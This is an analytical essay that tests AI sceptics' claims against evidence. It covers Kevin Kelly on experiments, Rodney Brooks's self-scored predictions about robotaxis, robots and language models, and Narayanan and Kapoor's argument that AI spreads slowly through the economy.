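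In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen disputed how much credit AI deserved. The group says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The two accounts could both be true, since Anthropic claimed only that Claude had helped. But if the group is right, Claude started from years of other people's research, so the case is poor evidence that a model can discover enzymes by thinking alone.

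Drugs offer a better test of Kelly's claim about calendar time. Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs, and to choose its target. The company took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate worth testing for safety, which it had by early 2021. The results of the first trial to look for signs of benefit appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, more than four years later. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the most promising dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial has to confirm the benefit.

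Another drug, a psoriasis pill called zasocitinib, has got further. In December 2025 Takeda reported that the pill had succeeded in two large final-stage trials. Its developers had used molecular simulations and machine learning to narrow down the candidates, as Kelly said simulations could, and then had to test the drug on patients at the usual pace.

AI-designed drugs may at least fail less often. A 2024 paper by Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, well above the usual rate. In Phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% passed, close to the historical average. Only ten molecules had finished Phase 2, so that figure could easily change. The Phase 2 result fits Kelly's argument, because AI can design a safe molecule without anyone knowing enough about the disease to choose the right target.

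Laboratory work also takes manual skill. Hong and colleagues tested whether LLMs help novices with it in a randomised trial reported in February 2026. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to do a series of biology tasks with either LLMs and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the LLM group and 7% of the other group completed the core series, a difference well within chance. The LLM group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the tasks were pooled, the LLM group's estimated success rate was 1.4 times the other group's, but the range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so LLMs could have lowered the success rate, left it unchanged or more than doubled it.

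The trial ran in the summer of 2025 with the models available then, and later models may be better for teaching. The participants were also beginners repeating known procedures, so the trial is weak evidence about what AI can do for an expert looking for something new.

### Better experiments, and fewer of them

The best reply to Kelly is that intelligence matters most in deciding which experiment to do. Astronomers had known for decades that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet must be to pull it off course. Astronomers in Berlin pointed a telescope there and found Neptune the same night, within about a degree of his prediction. Everyone had access to the same data, but his calculation saved the astronomers a long search of the sky. The reply also applies to Kelly's remark about the collider, since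 smarter physicists might find something new in the data they already have.

To see how large the saving can be, suppose a laboratory has 1,024 blood samples and knows that exactly one is infected. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. A better plan is to mix a little from each of half the samples, test the mixture to learn which half contains the infected one, and repeat with that half. Since $1{,}024 = 2^{10}$, ten tests are always enough. But no method, however clever, can guarantee an answer in nine, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible combinations.

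If each test takes a day, a good plan cuts more than a year's work to ten days. The laboratory could also prepare ten overlapping mixtures in advance and test them all at once, which would take one day, but it could never finish in an hour. Thinking can greatly reduce the number of experiments and rounds, but the work still takes at least as long as the slowest experiment the plan requires.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the boldest version of this reply in his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*. He claimed that a superintelligence watching an apple fall on a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, at least as one hypothesis among others. But thinking of a hypothesis is only part of a discovery. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier used the same reasoning to propose another planet, Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. General relativity explained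 Mercury's orbit instead. Astronomers could learn only from observation that Le Verrier was right about Neptune and wrong about Vulcan.

The most direct evidence of the size of the effect today comes from automated laboratories in which software chooses each experiment based on earlier results. In 2025, Adesiji and colleagues surveyed published comparisons and found that such software typically needed about one-sixth as many experiments as the method it was compared with. That method was often random choice, which an experienced chemist would also beat. Insilico says that it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules for each drug program, whereas conventional projects often need thousands, but this is the company's account of its own product.

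Both figures come from searches in which people had already decided what to look for and how to measure it. Nobody has a comparable figure for open-ended questions such as why cells age, where the hard part is knowing what to measure. In drug development, the saving would matter most in clinical trials. If the Phase 2 pass rate rose from 40% to 80%, companies would need half as many Phase 2 trials for each success. The same research budget could then produce many more drugs, although patients would still have to wait for each drug's trials to finish.

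Kelly wrote that without experiments "an intelligence can have thoughts but not results". That claim no longer holds as worded in mathematics, where a proof is a result. It does hold on its strongest reading, which is that thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed to understand the physical world but can't replace them all or make a cell grow faster. Kelly also predicted that there will be no instant discoveries on the day a smarter-than-human AI appears, but this can't be tested yet.

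The surviving claim is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would cure ageing in a week. It is less reason to doubt that one could be dangerous, because in software, as in mathematics, a machine can test most of its ideas in seconds.

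## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions and his own scoring of them

Rodney Brooks attached years to his predictions, which most of the other critics avoided, and then scored them himself in public. His list of 1 January 2018 has three tables, one on self-driving cars, one on robotics and AI, and one on space travel. He labelled predictions NET ("no earlier than" a given year), BY (by the end of a given year) or NIML ("not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050, when he will be 95). A few have both a NET and a BY year to mark a window. He promised to review the list every New Year's Day until 2050.

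Brooks based his dates on how far each idea had already progressed. If nobody had shown an idea working in a laboratory, he assumed it was a long way off, even if the physics allowed it. If prototypes existed, he shortened his estimate only a little. He expected something soon only if people already widely used versions of it and the remaining work was gradual.

By 2026, few of the predictions had dates coming up soon. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) stopped using the long tables halfway through the year. He judged seven predictions before their dates, none more than 18 months early, and left 19 open.

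### The count so far

Without the space table, the list contains 39 dates, of which Brooks has settled 23. This is how they come out if one follows his written comments and counts every date separately, as he does:

| His verdict | Cars | Robotics and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 8 | 10 |
| Too optimistic | 1 | 2 |
| Too pessimistic | 0 | 1 |
| "Hemming and hawing" | 1 | 0 |
| Still open | 9 | 7 |

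The one prediction Brooks called too pessimistic was about AI. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) described it as "hot headed". The two AI predictions in the "too optimistic" row are both about a single conversational agent.

Eighteen out of 23 is a good score, but 18 of the 23 settled dates were also "no earlier than" dates. Only five predictions required something to happen by a certain year. Three of those were about academics and journalists discussing the limits of deep learning, and a fourth was about the next big thing in AI. The fifth, about a conversational agent, was the only one that required engineers to deliver a working product, and Brooks says he got it wrong.

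### Taxis without drivers

Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service with "arbitrary pick and drop off locations" would operate in a major American city before 2032, even in a limited area. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo now had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He introduced a new verdict, "hemming and hawing", instead of marking himself wrong. It covers things that seem to have arrived early but aren't what companies had promised.

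Brooks objects that people still help the cars. Passengers can call customer agents from inside the car, remote staff advise a car that gets stuck, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door left open. The remote staff don't steer or brake, but they might tell a car to change lanes to go around a truck that isn't going to move. Brooks cited reports that they give such advice every one or two miles. Waymo doesn't advertise a figure, but an anonymous reader in the online discussion *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025) had heard from friends that the cars go more than 100 miles between these interventions.

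A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much Waymo's cars depend on human help. The cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for help at once that some waited long enough to block intersections. Brooks inferred that Waymo had too few people on duty. The episode also suggests that each helper normally looks after many cars. In 2020 Waymo wouldn't say whether its overseers watched more than one car each.

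In his first review, in January 2019, Brooks wrote that truly driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle, "or even operating it remotely", so he didn't invent this strict definition later to save the prediction. But a remote worker who answers a car's query isn't operating the car. An outside reader of the 2018 wording would probably say that someone who calls a Waymo, rides alone and gets out near home has taken a driverless taxi. Waymo sometimes drops Brooks half a block from his house, but that hardly makes the destination less arbitrary. The service he described in 2018 has therefore arrived sooner than he predicted.

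Brooks has a better defence in his original post, which said that his milestones for driverless cars meant viable businesses and that the true test was whether their owners were "actually making money at it". In January 2026 he put Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year, which is small for a company that had raised $5.6 billion to expand. If a service counts only when it covers its costs without human help, the prediction cannot be tested yet.

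The cars can need help and still be safe. In January 2025 Brooks wrote that the promised safety advantage wasn't holding up with real data. But a 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with human driving, and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Waymo staff helped write the study, so it isn't fully independent, but the differences are large.

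The press also judged the technology too soon. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* said that sceptics had been vindicated when officials ordered robotaxis off the streets. The order applied to Cruise, which General Motors shut down that December after spending about $10 billion. Waymo kept operating and gave 4 million rides in 2024.

### Fifty cities by 2028

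Brooks also predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo operated in five of them at the end of 2025: San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It promised to add five more in Florida and Texas in 2026, and in mid-2026 Brooks expected it to do so. Waymo would then have to grow from ten cities to 50 in 2027 to prove him wrong. Zoox, Amazon's much smaller rival, covers parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas.

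This prediction is almost certainly right, and the date may prove to be a good one. If Waymo kept doubling the number of cities it serves every year, it would have 20 at the end of 2027, 40 at the end of 2028 and 80 at the end of 2029, so it would pass 50 less than two years after the earliest date Brooks allowed. Doubling is far from guaranteed, though. Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars contributed to traffic jams lasting hours in San Francisco.

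For this prediction, Brooks counted services with remote helpers, even though he had meant cars with no help at all. He presented this as a concession, and it does make the prediction easier to refute. But it doesn't affect his score, because Waymo is far short of 50 cities. He would have lost the point if he had made the same concession on the 2032 prediction.

### The next big thing

In 2018 Brooks predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He added that somebody would already be working on it and that papers about it already existed. He now says the next big thing was large language models (LLMs). The dates fit, because ChatGPT and its rivals dominated AI in 2023 and the transformer paper had come out in 2017. He admits that he had no idea it would be LLMs and that he was lucky with the year.

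LLMs, however, are a form of deep learning. They are neural networks with many layers, and developers train them with backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to adjust the weights. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) listed transformers among the candidates for the next big thing and complained that all the candidates derived from deep learning. He wrote that if nothing else came along, he would be "terribly disappointed" and would probably have to give himself a bad grade. Nothing else did, but two years later he gave himself a good grade.

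In the comments under Brooks's 2018 post, a reader called Yann objected that the general idea of deep learning wasn't going away. Brooks agreed, and said he meant that the hype would move to a new "poster child" for AI. On that reading his prediction holds, because the excitement did move to LLMs. As worded, the prediction can't be judged yet, because something that goes beyond deep learning could still appear before the end of 2027.

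Brooks was much less perceptive about LLMs themselves. In January 2021 he listed GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, among the year's "overhyped stupidities". A year later he thought there was something going on with language models, but nothing as important as people imagined. By 2025 he was calling their command of language miraculous, while arguing that they are often "essentially looking up" answers in their training. Looking up does produce some of their answers, but it can't explain how GPT-6 Astra solved Erdős problems that had no known solutions.

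Brooks's main complaint is that LLMs produce text that sounds like an answer, whether or not it is true. The first time he used ChatGPT, to adapt a compiler for Apple's M1 chip, it gave him detailed instructions for calling library functions that didn't exist. He thinks that more training won't necessarily fix this and that developers should constrain the models with other software. Such software has helped, for example by running the code a model has written and reporting the errors. But more training has also helped a great deal, and accounts for most of the improvement in reasoning models.

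In January 2026 Brooks credited coding assistants with "real progress", though he called coding a narrow field. In 2017 he had said that no program understood code as well as a student in their first month. That was fair at the time, but Claude's work at Anthropic shows that it is no longer true.

Brooks forecast that AI would for a long time consist of "point solutions", each good for one job. LLMs have also made this forecast outdated, since one model can now translate, teach, write programs and prove theorems. But Brooks had mentioned chimpanzees as well as people, and no machine can yet match a chimpanzee's range of physical skills. On its strongest reading, as a claim about intelligence and physical skill together, the forecast still holds.

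Brooks also warned of another AI winter, a period when funding and interest collapse. In a passage that the Los Angeles Times quoted in January 2024, he told readers to get their thick coats because one might be "just around the corner". Two years later he was complaining about the craziest hype he had seen in 50 years in the field. The winter still hasn't come, but he had said only that it might, so he wasn't strictly wrong.

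### The conversational agent

Brooks predicted a conversational agent that "carries long term context" and doesn't easily fall into recognisable, repeated patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. The 2025 date is the only one in either table without a label such as "no earlier than", so it isn't clear whether later deployment would make the prediction wrong.

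Brooks thinks ChatGPT passed the test about patterns in 2023 but still fails the one about context. In his January 2026 review he wrote, "I was too optimistic." An LLM can use only the text in front of it. He wants it to have something like a memory of events, and probably a model that keeps updating itself as it is used.

Another scorer might reverse Brooks's marks on both halves of the prediction. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations. The software adds relevant material from them to the model's input, and the model itself doesn't change. Human memory doesn't work that way, but the prediction asked only for long-term context. On the other half, many people can now recognise ChatGPT's prose after a paragraph or two. The prediction partly holds as worded, and Brooks graded himself more harshly on memory than he needed to.

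### Robots in the home

Brooks has done better with robots, where he has far more experience. He predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He expected no expensive product before 2030 and no affordable one before 2035.

iRobot, which he co-founded, has put 55 million cleaning robots into people's homes. He dismisses most videos of household humanoids as theatre, because the rooms have wide, clear walkways and no people in them. The best home robots find their way around well but can't manage a single step. Others have come closer than he allows. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, but it moved on wheels. The laboratory prediction therefore holds.

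Brooks then said, mistakenly, that the 2030 and 2035 dates were "in real danger" because nobody had yet managed the demonstration. A delay can't falsify a prediction that something will come no earlier than 2030. His mistake suggests that he thinks of these dates as estimates of when things will happen, even though he scores them as lower limits. If they are estimates, he has often been too optimistic, as he admits.

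The dates also conflict with his third law of robotics, which he published later. It says that a robot needs at least ten years of steady improvement after its first laboratory demonstrations before it works 99.9% of the time. By that rule, a home robot first demonstrated in 2027 would be ready in 2037 at the earliest, seven years after the first date he gave for an expensive product.

Brooks predicted that a robot able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet, would arrive no earlier than 2028. In mid-2026 he declared this prediction correct ahead of its date, because nobody had reliably demonstrated even one of the tasks. He had hoped in 2018 that governments would see how few carers there would be for an ageing population and pay for the basic research. They didn't, and he now expects these robots much later than 2028. He also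 declared early success for his prediction that robots able to carry a parcel from the van to inside the front door would arrive no earlier than 2028. There is little reason to dispute either judgement.

### Hands and humanoids

Brooks expected dexterous robot hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040, adding "I hope!" to the later date. That prediction can't be tested yet. In 2018 he said that the hands in wide use hadn't improved in 40 years. Since then, suction grippers have become much better at picking objects out of a jumbled pile, because their rubber cups change shape to fit what they touch. Hands with jointed fingers have improved slowly, despite all the effort to train them with machine learning.

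The two big problems for humanoid robots are hands and falling over. A walking humanoid stays upright by constantly correcting its balance, and when something goes wrong it may put a lot of energy into its motors very quickly. Factory robots have a red button that cuts the power, but pressing it on a balancing robot can make it fall on the person who pressed it. A light robot is safer, but it isn't strong enough to help someone out of bed.

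According to Brooks, humanoid robot companies' in-person demonstrations of handling objects still depend on a remote human operator, and some of the robots run for only minutes on a battery. One chief executive nevertheless expects humanoids in 10% of American homes by 2030. Brooks has a commercial interest in the matter, because his company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that many leaders of humanoid companies also thought their products were overhyped. The head of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer.

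Brooks goes too far when he says these robots have demonstrated no practical work. Agility Robotics said in November 2025 that its humanoid, Digit, had moved more than 100,000 plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia. This is useful work, though far from everything a person can do.

A machine could be superintelligent without having dexterous hands. But slow progress in robotics limits what such a machine could do without human help, so it matters more to forecasts of AI's effects on the world than to forecasts of how intelligent AI will become.

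### Marking his own work

The biggest weakness of Brooks's method is that slow progress can't prove a "no earlier than" prediction wrong. Twelve of his 18 accurate predictions are about things that, by his account, still haven't happened. Someone who had written "not before 2050" for all twelve would have scored just as well on them so far, without knowing anything about when they will happen.

Brooks's predictions were still useful, because people with a lot of money at stake were predicting the opposite. He keeps a list of 20 forecasts by car and technology executives, mostly from 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none came true. In 2019 Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat all of them, but there were none on the road at the end of 2020.

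Probabilities would have shown how much credit each prediction deserves. A common measure, the Brier score, gives a forecaster a penalty of

$$(p-o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose one person had given Musk's million robotaxis a 90% chance and another had given them 5%. Their penalties would be 0.81 and 0.0025, which is a large difference. But if one person gave robots for elderly care a 5% chance of arriving by 2028 and another gave them 1%, their penalties would differ by only 0.0024.

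Brooks's windows are better tests than his lower limits, because an event can miss a window by coming too early or too late. He gave only three windows in these two tables, for the next big thing, robot hands, and a city banning human drivers from a sizeable area (2027 to 2031). He now thinks the city ban will miss its window, since no city except perhaps Singapore has considered it.

He also decides for himself what counts. One reader in the discussion of *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* thought his standard for driverless cars was so ambiguous that nothing Waymo did would ever meet it. Another suggested using an independent forecasting site such as Metaculus, where "driverless" would have had to be defined before anyone forecast and someone else would have judged the result. The new category, hemming and hawing, has made this problem worse. It began as something between right and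 wrong, but in mid-2026 Brooks wrote that he does "want to claim accuracy" in such cases.

Brooks's bias also sometimes works against him. He had predicted that freeway lanes reserved for driverless cars would appear no earlier than 2021, and none had appeared. In 2022 he changed his verdict from correct to too optimistic, and asked whether he deserved any credit for predicting the absence of things nobody was working on. Companies have also changed the meanings of words. In 2018 a flying car had to be able to drive on roads, but the machines that companies now sell under that name can't move on the ground after they land.

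Unlike most forecasters, Brooks has left a public record detailed enough to check, and it contains a small mistake that he doesn't seem to have noticed. He says he has never changed the original predictions. But the original list and the reviews of 2019 and 2021 give 2022 as the earliest date for a first, restricted driverless taxi service, and from January 2022 the table gives 2021. The change was probably a copying error, and it didn't help him, because he waited until the start of 2022 to call the prediction correct.

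### The next ten years

Brooks first published a new set of predictions, *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, in 2025, and he is scoring it from 2026 through 2035. He predicts only whether something will happen by the end of that decade, without giving earlier dates or probabilities. The tests in the right-hand column are not his, but they follow from his wording.

| Subject | Prediction | What would count against it |
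|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | The successful ones will imitate physical systems directly, for problems in materials and physics | A quantum computer that succeeds commercially at general, step-by-step calculation |
| Self-driving cars | Only Waymo and Zoox will decide whether they succeed in the US | A third company that builds a large driverless service |
| Humanoid robots | Deployed hands will stay "pathetic" next to human ones, and walking robots will stay unsafe near people unless their mechanics change | Hands in ordinary use that come close to human skill, or walking robots of the present kind that work safely beside people |
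| Neural computation | Researchers will try artificial neurons far more complex than today's, but no clear winner will emerge by 2036 | One new design that clearly replaces today's networks |
| LLMs | The good ones will be able to explain which data led to an answer, and other software will box them in | Safe, widely used models that can do neither |

The prediction about cars is the easiest to check, because Tesla is trying to be the third company. In late 2025 its paying passengers in Austin still rode with an employee in the front seat. The prediction about LLMs is the hardest to check, because nearly every company already surrounds its models with other software, and Brooks hasn't said how good an explanation has to be.

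The prediction about humanoids leaves little time for his older one about hands to come true. If deployed hands are still pathetic in 2036, engineers will have at most about four years to make dexterous ones generally available by 2040. By his own third law, the first laboratory demonstrations of such hands would have to come by about 2030. Brooks also expects companies to keep calling their robots humanoid after giving them wheels, extra arms and suction cups, so he may have to argue about the meaning of that word too.

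## The claim that AI spreads slowly through the economy

Rodney Brooks chose late dates partly because he thinks new technology takes far longer to spread than its makers expect. He argued this in a 2017 essay, which MIT Technology Review published in shorter form as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. The claim is about how quickly people and companies adopt machines, so AI could become much more capable without refuting it.

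### Relays in new factories

Brooks was reacting to a MarketWatch story that forecast robots would take half of all jobs in 10 to 20 years. It predicted that the number of American grounds and maintenance workers would fall from a million to 50,000. Brooks found no robots doing such work at the time and no realistic demonstrations of it. The forecast's earliest date is 2027, and people still do almost all of this work.

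Brooks blamed forecasts of rapid AI adoption on experience with web software. Facebook could release new features almost hourly, because an extra copy of a program costs next to nothing and engineers can quickly withdraw a faulty one. But hardware is expensive to replace, so its owners keep it for decades. Brooks expected many of the cars sold in 2017 to still be on the road in 2040, and he had seen factory PCs still running Windows 3.0, which came out in 1990.

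Brooks's best example is the programmable logic controller, the device that runs most factory machinery. Manufacturers introduced it in 1968 to replace electromechanical relays, and even in new factories engineers still program it as though it were a network of 24-volt relays. To change the order of the machines' steps, a factory typically has to hire consultants for weeks and then have tradespeople rewire the equipment. One big manufacturer told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years.

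Brooks has since argued that purely digital changes can be just as slow. In *The Myth Buster*, an interview posted by his company Robust AI, he gives the example of IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses. The switch from IPv4 was supposed to take two years, starting in 2001, but more than half of internet traffic still used the old system in 2024. This is an extreme case, though, because a company that switched early gained little when it still had to reach everyone who hadn't. A chatbot, by contrast, is useful to one person even if nobody else has it.

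### One good performance

The essay also warns against inferring broad competence from a single performance. If a stranger tells us that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume she also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that people don't eat them. In 2017 a program could label the photo correctly but couldn't answer questions about either, because it only labelled images. People who heard about the label assumed the program had all the knowledge a person would need to produce it.

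Any leading language model can now answer the Frisbee questions, but people still make the mistake. In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously overtake them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his forecast, which he has since withdrawn. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes advising other doctors and taking biopsies. These figures cover only one hospital, so they don't show how AI affected the whole profession, and the clinic might have hired even more radiologists without AI.

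In the longer version of the essay, Brooks describes asking a hardware-store employee for electrical fittings and getting directions to the garden tools. We would conclude that the employee doesn't know the store and ask someone else next time. With machines, one failure is as unreliable a guide to general competence as one success. Chilson and Schwitzgebel made this point about AI's strange errors.

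Brooks's statement that AI systems were "incredibly narrow" is now out of date, and so is his forecast of point solutions. His warning against generalising from one success still holds, because machines' abilities remain very uneven.

### Twenty years for software, fifty for the economy

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) estimated how slowly technology spreads. A new idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype grows much faster. For example, advertisements for AI agents went from none of San Francisco's buses to most of them in about a year. Software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass adoption, and hardware takes longer. A technology reshapes the world's economy only after more than 50 years of large-scale use.

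Brooks's example for software is Linux, a free operating system from 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. When a reader suggested that adoption cycles might be getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake about all his earlier examples.

Brooks's timescales are too uniform. He lists container shipping among the technologies that took over 50 years, but it began in 1956 and had transformed the world's major ports by the early 1980s. In his January 2026 review, he admitted he was surprised by how quickly SpaceX had scaled up its Falcon 9 rocket. The rocket is hardware, yet its total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years. Brooks chose his examples himself and didn't count the technologies that spread faster, so they can't establish what is typical.

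*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the fullest current statement of the claim. It predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that people can and should remain in control of AI as a tool, and that its effects will depend on institutions as well as on what the technology can do. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't mean that AI is minor.

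They divide the process into four stages. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates these with software: researchers invent the language model, a company turns it into a code editor, individuals start making simple apps with it, and eventually people adapt to a world of highly personalised software. Each stage has its own speed limit. Air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-20th-century technology, although the harm done by the delay is well known.

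This argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. In September 2025 the pair wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that readers shouldn't agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing, or disagree if a breakthrough came the next day. The argument also makes their thesis hard to test. When asked what 2027 would look like, they said it would be pretty much like 2025, and they declined to give scenarios for 2035 or 2045.

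### Who has it and who uses it

People who disagree about how fast AI is spreading are often measuring different things. Hundreds of millions of people can get access to a new model on the day it is released. How much they use it, how far companies reorganise around it and how much more those companies produce are separate questions.

| What changes | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
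| ChatGPT's weekly users, according to OpenAI | 100 million (November 2023) | About 900 million (February 2026) |
| US firms using AI in any business function, according to the Census Bureau | 18% | 22% (eight months later) |
| Firms with over $1 billion in revenue that are scaling up AI agents, according to McKinsey | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) |
| Firms reporting any effect of AI on earnings, according to McKinsey | About the same | 37% (2026) |

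Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT reached its first 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor say the chart that popularized this comparison is misleading, because Instagram was of little use until a user's friends had joined and Netflix required a subscription. They also say that two months is too short for people to change how they work, and that ChatGPT took another year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users.

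However, their count of users ended too early. ChatGPT already had about 700 million weekly users when they published that criticism, so the growth they described as slowing had sped up again.

Their point about use is stronger. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of free users chose one on any given day, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said the share rose to 7% within days of GPT-5's release, because the new version switched to reasoning automatically. For many people, having to choose a reasoning model from a menu had been the barrier. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between a model and a useful product, but it also shows that a developer can sometimes remove a barrier quickly.

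Other habits change slowly. In surveys by the American Medical Association, most doctors say they use AI, but that includes using software to transcribe dictated notes. In 2024, only 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

Narayanan and Kapoor also have a good explanation of why adoption feels faster than it is. In the 1990s, people waited for computers to get cheaper, and many had used the internet at work before paying for it at home. New AI features now arrive in software people already have, so they constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if they usually don't.

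### What companies do with it

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses about their recent use of AI. Until November 2025, it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and the share saying yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. The bureau then began asking about use in any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping. Joining the two series makes adoption appear to nearly double at the end of 2025, mostly because the question changed. The rise from 18% to 22% was measured entirely with the new question.

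Even that figure is a poor guide to how much of the economy uses AI. Most American firms are tiny, so the share of workers at firms that use AI is probably higher than 22%. But a firm counts as a user even if only one employee asked a chatbot to improve an email.

Companies that scale up AI agents have to make deeper changes, because they must decide which tasks to hand over and who checks the results. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that the share of firms with revenue above $1 billion doing this rose by 13 percentage points in a year, but the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings didn't rise. Some of the delay is normal, since companies pay for new systems before they benefit from them. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest a more lasting reason, which is that earlier technology has already sped up the parts of the work that software handles well, and the remaining delays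 often come from regulation or other outside constraints. Competition can also cancel out the gains, as when lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write twice as many documents and neither side ends up better off.

### More code, few extra users

Programming is the best place to look for a gain in output, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record their work. In a July 2026 study by He and colleagues, the number of pull requests per developer doubled. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other developers usually review before merging it. However, a corrected typo and a new payment system each count as one pull request. The count also leaves out the extra work for reviewers, who have twice as many proposals to read.

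Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work further, from coding to releases and downloads. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but raised releases, the finished versions that developers make available to users, by only 30%. There was no corresponding increase in downloads. Most of the extra activity therefore did not reach anyone outside the project.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen even if all the extra code is good. Suppose that coding takes a fraction $c$ of the time needed for a release, that AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. If releases come 1.3 times as often, then

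$$(1-c) + \frac{c}{2.8} = \frac{1}{1.3},$$

which makes $c$ about 0.36. Deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and the rest take the other 64% of the time. Even instant coding would then increase releases by only 56%, unless AI also sped up those other jobs. The 180% is the top of a range and some of the new code may be worthless, so 0.36 is only an illustration.

The gap between releases and downloads has a different cause. Users have limited time, and a new version of an app may replace the old one or take users from a competing app. Download counts also don't measure improvements in quality, so the gap doesn't show that the additional releases had no value.

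### Young workers

Employment can change before output does, because a manager can stop hiring beginners without reorganising anything. The best-known evidence comes from payroll records studied by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. In August 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% in relative terms. In their August 2026 update, they found that employment in that group was 19% below that of its peers.

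The evidence for workers as a whole is much less dramatic, and the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". Higher interest rates and a correction after the 2021 hiring boom also hurt young programmers, although the economists tried to account for shocks to particular firms by comparing workers within the same firm. Some managers may have cut junior hiring because of what they expect AI to do, in which case the gap would shrink if AI disappointed them. Even so, a gap of this size less than four years after ChatGPT is hard to reconcile with the idea that a technology has little effect in its first decade.

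### Faster than electricity

New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the reluctant remain. On the simplest curve of this kind, the share of users $s$ obeys

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = k\,e^{rt},$$

where $t$ is time in years, $k$ sets the starting point and $r$ measures the pace. This makes it possible to compare technologies at different points on their curves.

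PYMNTS's *Study Finds Americans Make AI a Daily Habit at Record Speed* cites the spread of electricity in American homes, from 1 in 7 in 1910 to 7 in 10 by 1930, which gives an $r$ of about 0.13. The Census figures for AI, which rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, give about 0.38. At the pace of electrification, that rise would have taken nearly two years. AI's pace is closer to that of smartphones. According to the Pew Research Center, 35% of American adults owned a smartphone in 2011 and 68% did in 2015, which gives about 0.33.

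If AI stayed on this curve, half of US firms would be using it by about the start of 2030 and nine in ten by about 2035. This forecast is imprecise because it relies on two rounded survey results. AI could also spread faster than electricity did, since asking a chatbot for help takes far less effort than wiring a house. Factories took much longer to benefit from electricity than to install it. Many owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and left the rest of the building alone. They gained much more after they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines to suit the work. Many factories made this change only in the 1920s, some 40 years after the first power stations.

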